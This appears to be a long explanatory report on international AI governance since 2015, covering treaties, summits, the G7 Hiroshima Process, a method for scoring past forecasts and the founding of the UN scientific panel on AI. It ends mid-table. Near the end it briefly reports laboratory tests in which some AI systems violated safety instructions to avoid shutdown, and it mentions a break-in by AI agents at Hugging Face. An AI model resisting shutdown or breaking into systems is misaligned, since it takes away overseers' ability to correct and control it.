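# International AI governance since 2015: what was expected and what happened

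## The steps people expected and the institutions they were modelled on

International AI governance is the set of declarations, standards, treaties, expert bodies and regular meetings through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Almost none of it existed in 2015. Since then, researchers, officials, company leaders and campaigners have named steps that governments should or would take, including a ban on autonomous weapons, a scientific panel, an inspection agency, regular summits and talks between the United States and China. An expectation, as used here, is any dated public statement about such a future step. It may be a call (a demand or proposal), a target date (a deadline that a government, body or campaign sets) or a prediction that something will or will not happen. Calls are distinct from predictions because people often call for things they think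 unlikely.

### Three waves of expectation

The first proposals concerned weapons. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners could cite the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions as precedents, and diplomats already had a forum in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. The expected step was fairly narrow, a ban on one class of weapon.

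From about 2018 attention widened to include everyday uses of AI, and the steps people expected became less binding. Governments, companies and professional bodies drew up ethical principles, and in December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an international expert panel. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Both documents set out values such as transparency, accountability and respect for human rights, but they are not legally binding.

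OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 began a third wave of expectations, about advanced AI itself and the dangers of misuse or loss of control. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That November, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged such risks at a summit in Britain. The older expectations remained, and diplomats were still discussing autonomous weapons while other officials, often from the same governments, discussed frontier models.

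### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research and makes no rules. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988. According to its factsheet (IPCC 2024), hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors. They assess the published literature, without doing original research for the panel, and use defined language to state how certain they are of each conclusion. Thousands of other experts review the drafts. The panel's reports may include projections of what different responses to climate change would lead to, but the panel does not tell policymakers which response to choose. The panel itself consists of government representatives from 195 member states, who make the major decisions in plenary sessions and elect the bureau that advises them on scientific and technical matters. The assessments underlie the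 negotiations at the UN climate conferences.

This mixture of science and diplomacy is hard to keep in balance, as Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, discusses in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible. An institution that fails to manage both loses authority. A call for "an IPCC for AI" can therefore mean either a body of governments that commissions science or a group of respected scientists who write reports. The UN's own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 independent experts, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

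### The nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The state makes an agreement with the agency and declares all its holdings of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, and inspectors then verify the declaration. Where safeguards apply, the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material.

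If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's Director General, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board calls on the offending state to remedy the breach and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board's own penalties are limited to curtailing the agency's assistance and asking for the return of materials. The agency's members can vote to suspend a persistent violator's privileges, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements that might serve as models for AI, draws attention to this limit.

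In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. For 75 states it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 92 others it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, in many cases because the state had not brought into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards at selected facilities under voluntary agreements. Copying this arrangement faithfully for AI would put the lightest inspection on the United States and China, where the most capable models come from.

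Formal findings of non-compliance are rare; a report from the VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases in the agency's history. The best known is Iran, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) covers in detail. An Iranian exile group, not an inspector, revealed undeclared nuclear facilities in August 2002. After an investigation, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council adopted resolutions requiring Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and Iran ignored most of their provisions. A 2015 agreement with six powers brought tighter limits and closer monitoring, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The Board made a second finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025. The agency has carried out almost no safeguards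 activities in Iran since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched military attacks on the country.

The IAEA can establish a good deal about a state that admits its inspectors, but much less about one that does not. Other governments decide whether to act on its findings. Someone who asks for "an IAEA for AI" may have in mind the inspections or the sanctions, but the IAEA has never had the power to impose sanctions.

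Nuclear models dominate proposals that deal with catastrophic risk, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful, partly for its warnings. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN after the Second World War, would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one account because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A proposal to freeze the present ranking of AI powers could meet the same objection.

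### From declaration to enforcement

International commitments vary in how firmly they bind a state, and news reports often blur the differences. Declarations are at the weaker end. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* says that negotiators often choose the word deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations, not creating obligations. But whether a document is binding depends on what the parties intended, whatever its title. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty.

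An ordinary treaty passes through several steps. Adoption fixes the text, usually by a vote or by the consent of the negotiating states, but does not bind any state. States then sign the treaty. If it also requires ratification, a state that signs expresses its intention to join but is not yet committed to the treaty's terms. It must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. According to the glossary of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, this duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

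A state gives its definitive consent to a treaty by ratifying it. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to seek approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. States may also attach reservations that exempt them from certain provisions, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undermine the treaty's purpose.

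Even then the treaty may not be in force, because most multilateral treaties first require a minimum number of ratifications, and some specify which countries must be among them. The IAEA's Statute opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and needed 18 ratifications, including those of at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It reached that threshold within a year. The 1969 Vienna Convention, which codifies the law of treaties, did not enter into force until January 1980, and START II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and Russia, never did. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

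A treaty in force binds only the states that have consented to it, and it may still lack any means of enforcement. Wasil and colleagues contrast two treaties that are both legally binding. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation whose inspectors can search member states for banned production. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work.

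### A timeline from 2015 to 2026

A milestone is a single international step whose arrival an outsider can check. The main ones so far are these:

- July 2015: AI and robotics researchers publish their open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- November 2017: A group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons meets formally for the first time, in Geneva.
- December 2018: Canada and France announce plans for an international panel on AI.
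- May 2019: The OECD adopts its AI Principles.
- June 2020: Canada, France and other founding members launch the Global Partnership on AI.
- November 2021: UNESCO adopts its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva.
- May 2024: The Council of Europe adopts the text of its AI convention.
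- May 2024: South Korea and Britain hold the second summit, in Seoul.
- September 2024: The AI convention opens for signature, on the 5th, as eucrim records.
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which includes a commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel on AI.
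- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- March 2026: The UN panel holds its first meeting, in New York.
- May 2026: The European Union ratifies the AI convention, according to the Council of Europe (2026).
- 1 July 2026: The UN panel publishes a preliminary report, the subject of Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
- 6 July 2026: The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens in Geneva, with two days of meetings on the programme in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).
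- 21 September 2026: The UN panel releases its first thematic brief, on a break-in by AI agents at the company Hugging Face.

### Who voices expectations

The people who forecast or demand these steps usually have a stake in how likely the steps seem. They may still be sincere, and their stake is not evidence about whether a given treaty will arrive, but it affects how much weight their confidence deserves.

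Campaigners need a goal that looks urgent and attainable. Volunteers and donors have little reason to support a ban that its advocates think hopeless, so campaigners have reason to name an early date and describe each meeting as progress. They may sound more pessimistic when a deadline is near, since the prospect of failure can also push governments to negotiate. Officials whose country hosts a summit or sponsors a resolution have similar reasons to sound optimistic, because a public target date puts pressure on other delegations. Doubt is more useful to a government that opposes a binding rule, because it may never have to vote against a ban if enough delegates come to regard it as unworkable.

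A company leader who asks for a world agency looks responsible and gives up little in the short term, because the agency would take years to build and would bind competitors too. In a debate over national law, the same company can benefit from the pessimistic argument that rival countries will never agree to limits, so limits at home would only give those countries the lead.

Scholars can win attention by proposing a bold new institution or by thoroughly criticizing someone else's proposal. They may also propose something without expecting it to happen. Hatz describes an argument by Zaidi and Dafoe that radical plans from the early nuclear age failed but widened the range of ideas that people could later take seriously. On that view, a proposal can be useful even if no government ever adopts it, and counting it as a failed prediction would misunderstand its purpose.

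Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where participants give probabilities for future events, score participants on accuracy, so they offer the least reward for sounding hopeful or doubtful. Their weakness is more in the choice of questions. Question writers favour events that are easy to settle, such as whether a country has signed a treaty by a certain day. It is much harder to write a yes-or-no question about whether inspectors would have real access, although for an inspection agency that is more important to know.

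## How to score a past expectation fairly

A fair comparison of what people expected with what happened takes five steps. The scorer collects statements from dated originals, sorts them by kind, writes down what would count as meeting each expectation, marks the outcome on four tests, and records whether any error was expecting too much or too little.

### From statement to criterion

The scorer copies the exact words and their date from the original source, which may be a communiqué, an open letter, a speech or a forecasting page. An interview in which someone recalls having foreseen a treaty can't replace the original, because people come to remember their old forecasts as closer to what happened than they were. News stories from the same week avoid that problem, but reporters shorten what was said, and two reporters can present the same sentence as different promises.

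Calls, target dates and predictions need separate tallies because they fail in different ways. If governments never create the IAEA-like body that OpenAI's leaders called for in 2023, they will have declined a proposal, but no forecast will have failed. A missed target date shows that a government or campaign did not deliver. Only a missed prediction shows that somebody misjudged the future. A prediction that came with a probability also gets a Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome.

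Before looking up what happened, the scorer then writes down what would count as the expectation being met. Forecasting platforms do this routinely and call the result resolution criteria. The scorer often already knows the outcome of an expectation from 2017 or 2023, so the criterion has to come from the statement's wording alone, and ideally a colleague who has not followed the subject should write it. Some statements are not clear enough to provide a criterion. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) describes this difficulty with the agency's own estimates, in which analysts rarely gave numerical probabilities and often nobody could clearly establish whether an event had occurred within the stated period. A forecast that countries will "move towards" oversight of AI has the same problem. The scorer should exclude such statements and report how many were excluded.

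### The four tests

Each expectation gets 0, one half or 1 on each of four tests: form, membership, powers and date. Form is the kind of step, such as a treaty, a declaration, a panel or a single meeting. Membership is who takes part, and date is when the step happens. Powers are what the step allows anyone to do, from issuing advice to inspecting a data centre.

| Test | 1 | ½ | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
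| Form | The kind of step expected | A weaker or partial version, such as a declaration in place of a treaty | Nothing of the kind |
| Membership | Everyone the statement named or plainly required | Some of them, with important gaps | None of those who mattered |
| Powers | All the powers expected | Some of them | None of them |
| Date | On time | Up to a year late | Later still, or never |

If the statement doesn't address a test, the scorer leaves that mark blank and gives the total out of three or two. If no step happens, every test that applies gets 0. If a forecaster named a particular year rather than a deadline, a step that happens early loses marks just as a late one does. For a prediction that a step will not happen, the scorer marks how much of that step happened, so a higher total means a worse forecast.

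The total is convenient, but it hides which marks were missed. Suppose governments founded an AI inspection agency on time and with all the expected members, but gave its inspectors no access to anything. The expectation would score 3 out of 4, even though the agency lacked the powers that would have made it worth having. The method gives powers and punctuality equal weight without proof that they deserve it. Readers can apply their own weights only if the scorer prints the four marks beside the total.

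The marks also stop at 1, so they cannot show that more happened than anyone expected. The scorer therefore records the direction of the error separately. It is an over-prediction if the forecaster predicted more than happened or predicted it too soon, and an under-prediction if the forecaster predicted less or predicted it too late. For a call or a target date, the scorer only needs to note whether the outcome fell short of the request, matched it or went beyond it.

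### The Hiroshima Process, marked

The G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) reproduces the English text of the leaders' communiqué on digital matters. In paragraph 38, the leaders told their ministers to establish a "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". Possible topics included governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. The end of 2023 is a target date, because the leaders were setting a deadline for ministers who answer to them.

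Even this short text is ambiguous, since the deadline could apply to setting up the process or to holding the discussions. The Japanese government's documents support both readings. In its summary of the leaders' working lunch, the ministers were to discuss the matter promptly and report results within the year, while in its provisional translation of the communiqué, they were to create the process within the year. Press reports also differed. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the process would start later in 2023, but according to *G7 Leaders Create "Hiroshima AI Process" to Discuss Generative AI Regulation* (2023), it would produce a report by the end of the year on standards for safety and trustworthiness. Anyone scoring from the second article would be checking a promise about standards, which the leaders did not make in the sentence that set the deadline.

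A scorer can deal with the ambiguity by using the most demanding official reading. The expectation then counts as met only if, by 31 December 2023, the ministers had set up a working group with the two partner bodies, discussed generative AI in it and reported results.

The G7 digital ministers went further in their statement of September 2023, undertaking to draft guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and to complete a comprehensive policy framework by the end of the year. The G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code on 30 October. Both cover matters such as testing for risks, reporting incidents, protecting models from theft and labelling AI-generated content. The leaders only called on organisations to commit to the code, which the European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes as voluntary.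 The ministers endorsed the full framework on 1 December.

| Test | Requested in May 2023 | Result by 1 December 2023 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A ministerial process to hold discussions | Discussions, a report, principles and a code | 1 |
| Membership | The G7, working inclusively with two partner bodies | The G7 and both bodies, with some outside consultation | 1 or ½ |
| Powers | Discussion only | Discussion, leading to a voluntary code | 1 |
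| Date | End of 2023 | Principles and code in October, framework in December | 1 |

Careful scorers could give membership either a full mark or a half. The full mark is defensible because both named partners took part and the G7 digital ministers, in their December 2023 statement, thanked stakeholders around the world for joining consultations. The argument for a half is that the leaders had asked for the process to run "in an inclusive manner", but in October they were still instructing ministers to consult developing and emerging economies, and in December the ministers listed outreach to partner governments as work for the following year. The full mark seems slightly better, because the leaders named the partners they wanted and never said how many other countries "inclusive" required. The record should include both totals, 4 with the full mark and 3½ with the half.

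The direction is beyond the request, since the leaders asked for discussions and received a code. The powers mark is 1 only because the leaders had asked for so little, so it does not show that the code is strong. Given the same events, a prediction in May 2023 that the G7 would adopt a binding code, monitored by an outside body, before the end of the year would have scored ½ for form, 1 for membership, 0 for powers and 1 for date. The total would be 2½, and the error would be an over-prediction.

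Monitoring came later and in a mild form. In December 2023 the ministers planned only to develop a proposal for it. The OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025, and the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* presents the first reports, from 19 organisations. By 19 November 2026 the OECD's list held 60 reports, several of them from organisations that had reported before and none from China. The reporting organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD publishes the reports without reviewing or verifying them. These later events do not change the score for the May target, because its deadline had already passed, but the lack of review would count heavily against a prediction of independent checks.

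### What a finer rubric reveals

Three possible marks on each of four tests still give a coarse score. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied a much finer scheme to company promises. The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Scoring only whether a company signed would give all 16 the same mark. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and checked each against what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

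The abstract of the published version gives an average score of 54%. The body of the paper gives 53.3%, and the 16 company scores it lists average 52.5%. Readers can find this small discrepancy only because the paper includes the individual scores. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

The indicators separate things that a single answer would merge. Every company belonged to a forum for sharing safety information. Yet only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the mark for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy, did worst of all. Eleven companies scored nothing on it and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the scores reported for individual companies.)

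A high average can also mislead if it includes companies the test does not apply to, so scorers should leave those results blank. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92.2%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and received the marks by default. The average among the eight that did make them was 83.9%.

Zeros are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave a 0 whenever they found no public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company might guard its model weights well but, for sound security reasons, not disclose how. The study therefore measures disclosed compliance, which may be less than actual compliance. Some commitments were also so vague that they were hard to score even generously. Meta, for example, received the mark for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety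 organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Two of the authors independently marked all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a final score. The two markers disagreed on about a quarter of the marks even though the questions were yes-or-no and taken almost word for word from the source, so scorers who must also decide when to give a half mark should expect plenty of disagreement. They can still attach a source and a reason to every mark, as the study did.

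### How scoring goes wrong

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after an event, that one had expected it all along. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested it on diplomacy. Early in 1972 they asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. After the visits they asked the same students, without warning, to recall or reconstruct their estimates. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months). For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower odds than they had, hardly more than chance.

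The participants were students, but experts seem to have the same trouble. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. In 1992–93 they remembered giving probabilities that were, on average, 31 percentage points higher than their original answers, according to a passage quoted in *I Thought Sunak Would Be PM. Here's What I Got Wrong*.

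In a later study, *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants again recalled their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. The memory effect is the main concern when scoring old forecasts, and Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) replicated it in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*.

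Scorers are also prone to hindsight bias, even when they have the original wording in front of them. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%. Readers told that the British had won put it at 57.2%, though they were supposed to judge from the earlier information alone. Explaining the bias to people and asking them to correct for it did not help. The Center suggests asking whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise, which may recover some of the earlier uncertainty. A tally affected by hindsight bias will record too few surprises, because nearly every milestone will seem to have been predictable.

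Selection bias enters earlier, when the scorer gathers statements. People remember a demand for a world agency or a ban on killer robots, and forget an official's correct prediction that a committee would finish a report by December. Bold statements are more likely to fall short, so a collection of famous ones will make observers look too optimistic. The bias can also make observers look too accurate, if people choose an obscure forecast only because it came true. Either way, the collection consists mostly of quotations that other writers have already used. A better method is to choose a set of documents first, such as every G7 communiqué since 2015, and include every expectation in it. That search would find the Hiroshima target, which takes up only half a sentence in a very long paragraph.

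Moving the criterion means changing what counts after seeing the result. *Experts Reluctant to Admit They Were Wrong*, a short report on Tetlock's interviews, records that most experts whose forecasts had failed shrugged off the errors and claimed to have been "almost" right. Words such as "almost", "in effect" and "in spirit" are the usual signs. Critics also move the criterion, but they make it stricter. Someone who marks the Hiroshima target as a failure because the code is voluntary has added a condition that the leaders never set. Writing down the criterion and dating it makes both kinds of change easy to spot.

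Counting a renamed or repackaged body as new inflates the number of new bodies. In December 2023, G7 ministers endorsed a framework with four elements and acknowledged that they had already published some of them. The OECD's report dated from September, and the principles and code for developers from October. The additions were cooperation on projects and a set of principles for everyone involved with AI, which repeated the existing eleven and added a twelfth. Entering the October and December documents as two codes would credit the same work twice. Similarly, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework in May 2026, with pledges from more than 50 organisations. The new version has a simpler form and different questions for different kinds of company, but the underlying code is the same and reporting is still voluntary. A relaunch should get a new entry only if the members,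 mandate or powers have changed. If the list of milestones keeps growing but the list of separate institutions does not, the scorer has probably counted some milestones twice.

The last error is to score a prediction before its deadline. A forecaster who said that the Council of Europe's AI convention, still short of ratifications, would enter into force by the end of 2028 may well turn out to be wrong, but the prediction can't be scored as wrong yet. Counting only early successes is a subtler form of the same error. A prediction that a treaty will arrive by 2028 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until 2028 is over. If a scorer in 2026 counts the early successes and leaves out undecided predictions, forecasters who expect a lot will look better than they are. To avoid this, the scorer counts a prediction only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer was clear long before.

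## A scientific panel for AI like the climate panel

A scientific panel is a good first case for the four tests because its sponsors, France and Canada, wrote down what it would do and when it would start. Three successors have followed: the Global Partnership on AI, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel. They differ in who takes part and how much of the field they cover.

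### The French and Canadian proposal

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed an international panel in March 2018, when he released his country's AI strategy. On 7 June he and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called for an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for research results and good practice. The call appeared in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which set no date for forming the group.

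In December Trudeau announced a mandate for what the two governments now called the International Panel on AI. According to the text he published, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request and set up working groups. It would cover the whole field, from technical advances and economic change to human rights and geopolitics. The mandate did not include the climate panel's most distinctive procedure, in which governments approve the summary of each report line by line.

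Supporters and critics still treated the climate panel as the model. Miailhe (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argued that AI resembled climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, so governments needed a similar base of agreed facts. He credited the climate panel's work with eventually leading to the Paris Agreement. He also acknowledged criticism that the panel expressed certainty imprecisely and paid too little attention to political and cultural differences. An AI panel would have a further problem with sources, because much writing on AI appears outside scientific journals and some of it is fear-mongering.

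The same month, Chivot argued in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* that the climate panel was the wrong model for AI. The climate panel studies a subject "where there is an objective truth", she wrote, but experts cannot settle how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technological progress. She wanted the G7 to encourage joint work between research laboratories instead. Her objection is a good one against a panel meant to settle policy, but weaker against one that only assesses evidence, since the climate panel also leaves such choices to governments.

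In May 2019, the sponsors announced that the new body would be "formally launched later this year at the Biarritz Summit", the G7 meeting that France hosted in August (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). They promised a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual conference of experts. The announcement listed Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest, but not the United States.

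### The Global Partnership on AI

The project did not launch at the Biarritz summit. The G7 leaders only acknowledged the proposal there, according to a timeline in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that by January 2020 the sponsors had renamed the project the Global Partnership on AI, and that the United States was the only G7 country still refusing to join.

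According to The Next Web (2020), White House officials feared that the group would damage American technology firms, although the group could not regulate companies and its recommendations would not be legally binding. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, tried to change their minds by arguing that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want a Chinese model in which governments use AI to control the population.

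In May 2020 the United States became the last G7 member to agree to join the partnership, the South China Morning Post reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said the pandemic had shown why AI should develop in line with privacy, freedom and civil liberties. The partnership's limited powers had not changed since the White House first objected to them, but the administration could now present membership as a stand with other democracies against China.

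Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 15 June 2020. They included all the participants named in the 2019 announcement, plus the United States, Australia, Mexico, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. Their joint statement (GPAI, 2020) committed them to "shared democratic values" as set out in the OECD's AI recommendation. China was not a member, and its membership would have been hard to reconcile with that commitment.

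The work had changed along with the name. At the launch, Science|Business reported that the partnership's stated aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Its experts worked in separate groups, on themes such as data governance and the future of work, and did not produce a regular survey of the science as a whole. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, co-chaired the group on responsible AI and went on to lead both later efforts.

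The partnership grew to 29 members before it merged with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024, keeping its name. The combined body began with 44 member countries, according to the OECD (2024), and was open to others that committed to the OECD's recommendation. Members now take part on an equal footing, whether or not they belong to the OECD.

### The report commissioned at Bletchley

The release of ChatGPT revived interest in a scientific assessment, this time on a much narrower subject. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned a report on the state of the science of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), Bengio chaired the report and had full editorial control. Representatives of thirty nations, the European Union and the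 UN could comment on drafts and record dissent, but could not approve or block the text. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024.

The report could appear this quickly partly because it left so much out. It covered only general-purpose AI, not recommendation algorithms or facial recognition, which were already affecting millions of people. It addressed risks but not benefits, and relied on published sources, although AI companies don't publish much of the most recent data. Most of the countries involved were rich. Ireland's representative objected in a short dissent that the general tone was "excessively negative".

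Britain gave the report a mandate of only one year, but it has continued as a series. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, while the experts kept full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

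### How the UN created its panel

The UN's version began with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel but declined to recommend an agency. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, describes the present panel as the direct result of that recommendation.

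Governments were already negotiating the same idea. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which it decided to establish the panel but left the details for later. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on those details, which took most of a year. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), then created a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in their personal capacity. It also created the Global Dialogue, where the panel presents its annual report.

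The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus as a strong signal that the UN remained relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States chose not to force a vote on the AI panel, although at the same meeting it forced one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

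More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and Guterres recommended a list. When the General Assembly considered the list in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

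The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected that the expert Russia had nominated had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

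The United States was almost alone in opposing the panel. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's objection. China and Germany also have two members each, the most the resolution allows any country.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. It elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel met in person for three days in Madrid in April and did the rest of its work in more than 60 online meetings.

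### What the first report found

The panel published its first findings on 1 July, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its central finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. The panel cites research in which the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

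The panel gives equal attention to who controls the technology. It cites estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but poor countries lag far behind rich ones, and most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also describes benefits. For example, researchers have used AI to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and radiologists have used it to detect breast cancer earlier.

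The panel describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make major decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes and technical standards, and found that people rarely measure whether the instruments work in practice.

The panel could not determine whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across whole economies, or what the overall effect on jobs will be. It found that AI is making it easier for people without much training to develop biological agents, but could not establish how large the danger is. The report does not cover military uses or autonomous weapons, because the General Assembly limited the panel to the non-military domain.

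The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That makes it easier for the 40 members to agree, but it also hides how many of them doubted any particular finding. Three months is a short time for such a broad survey, and the panel calls the result a baseline for wider consultation. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

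### The two mandates compared

The UN panel resembles the climate panel in its stated relation to policy, but in most other respects the UN chose a different design.

| | Climate panel | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of text | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | The 40 members decide; governments have no approval stage |
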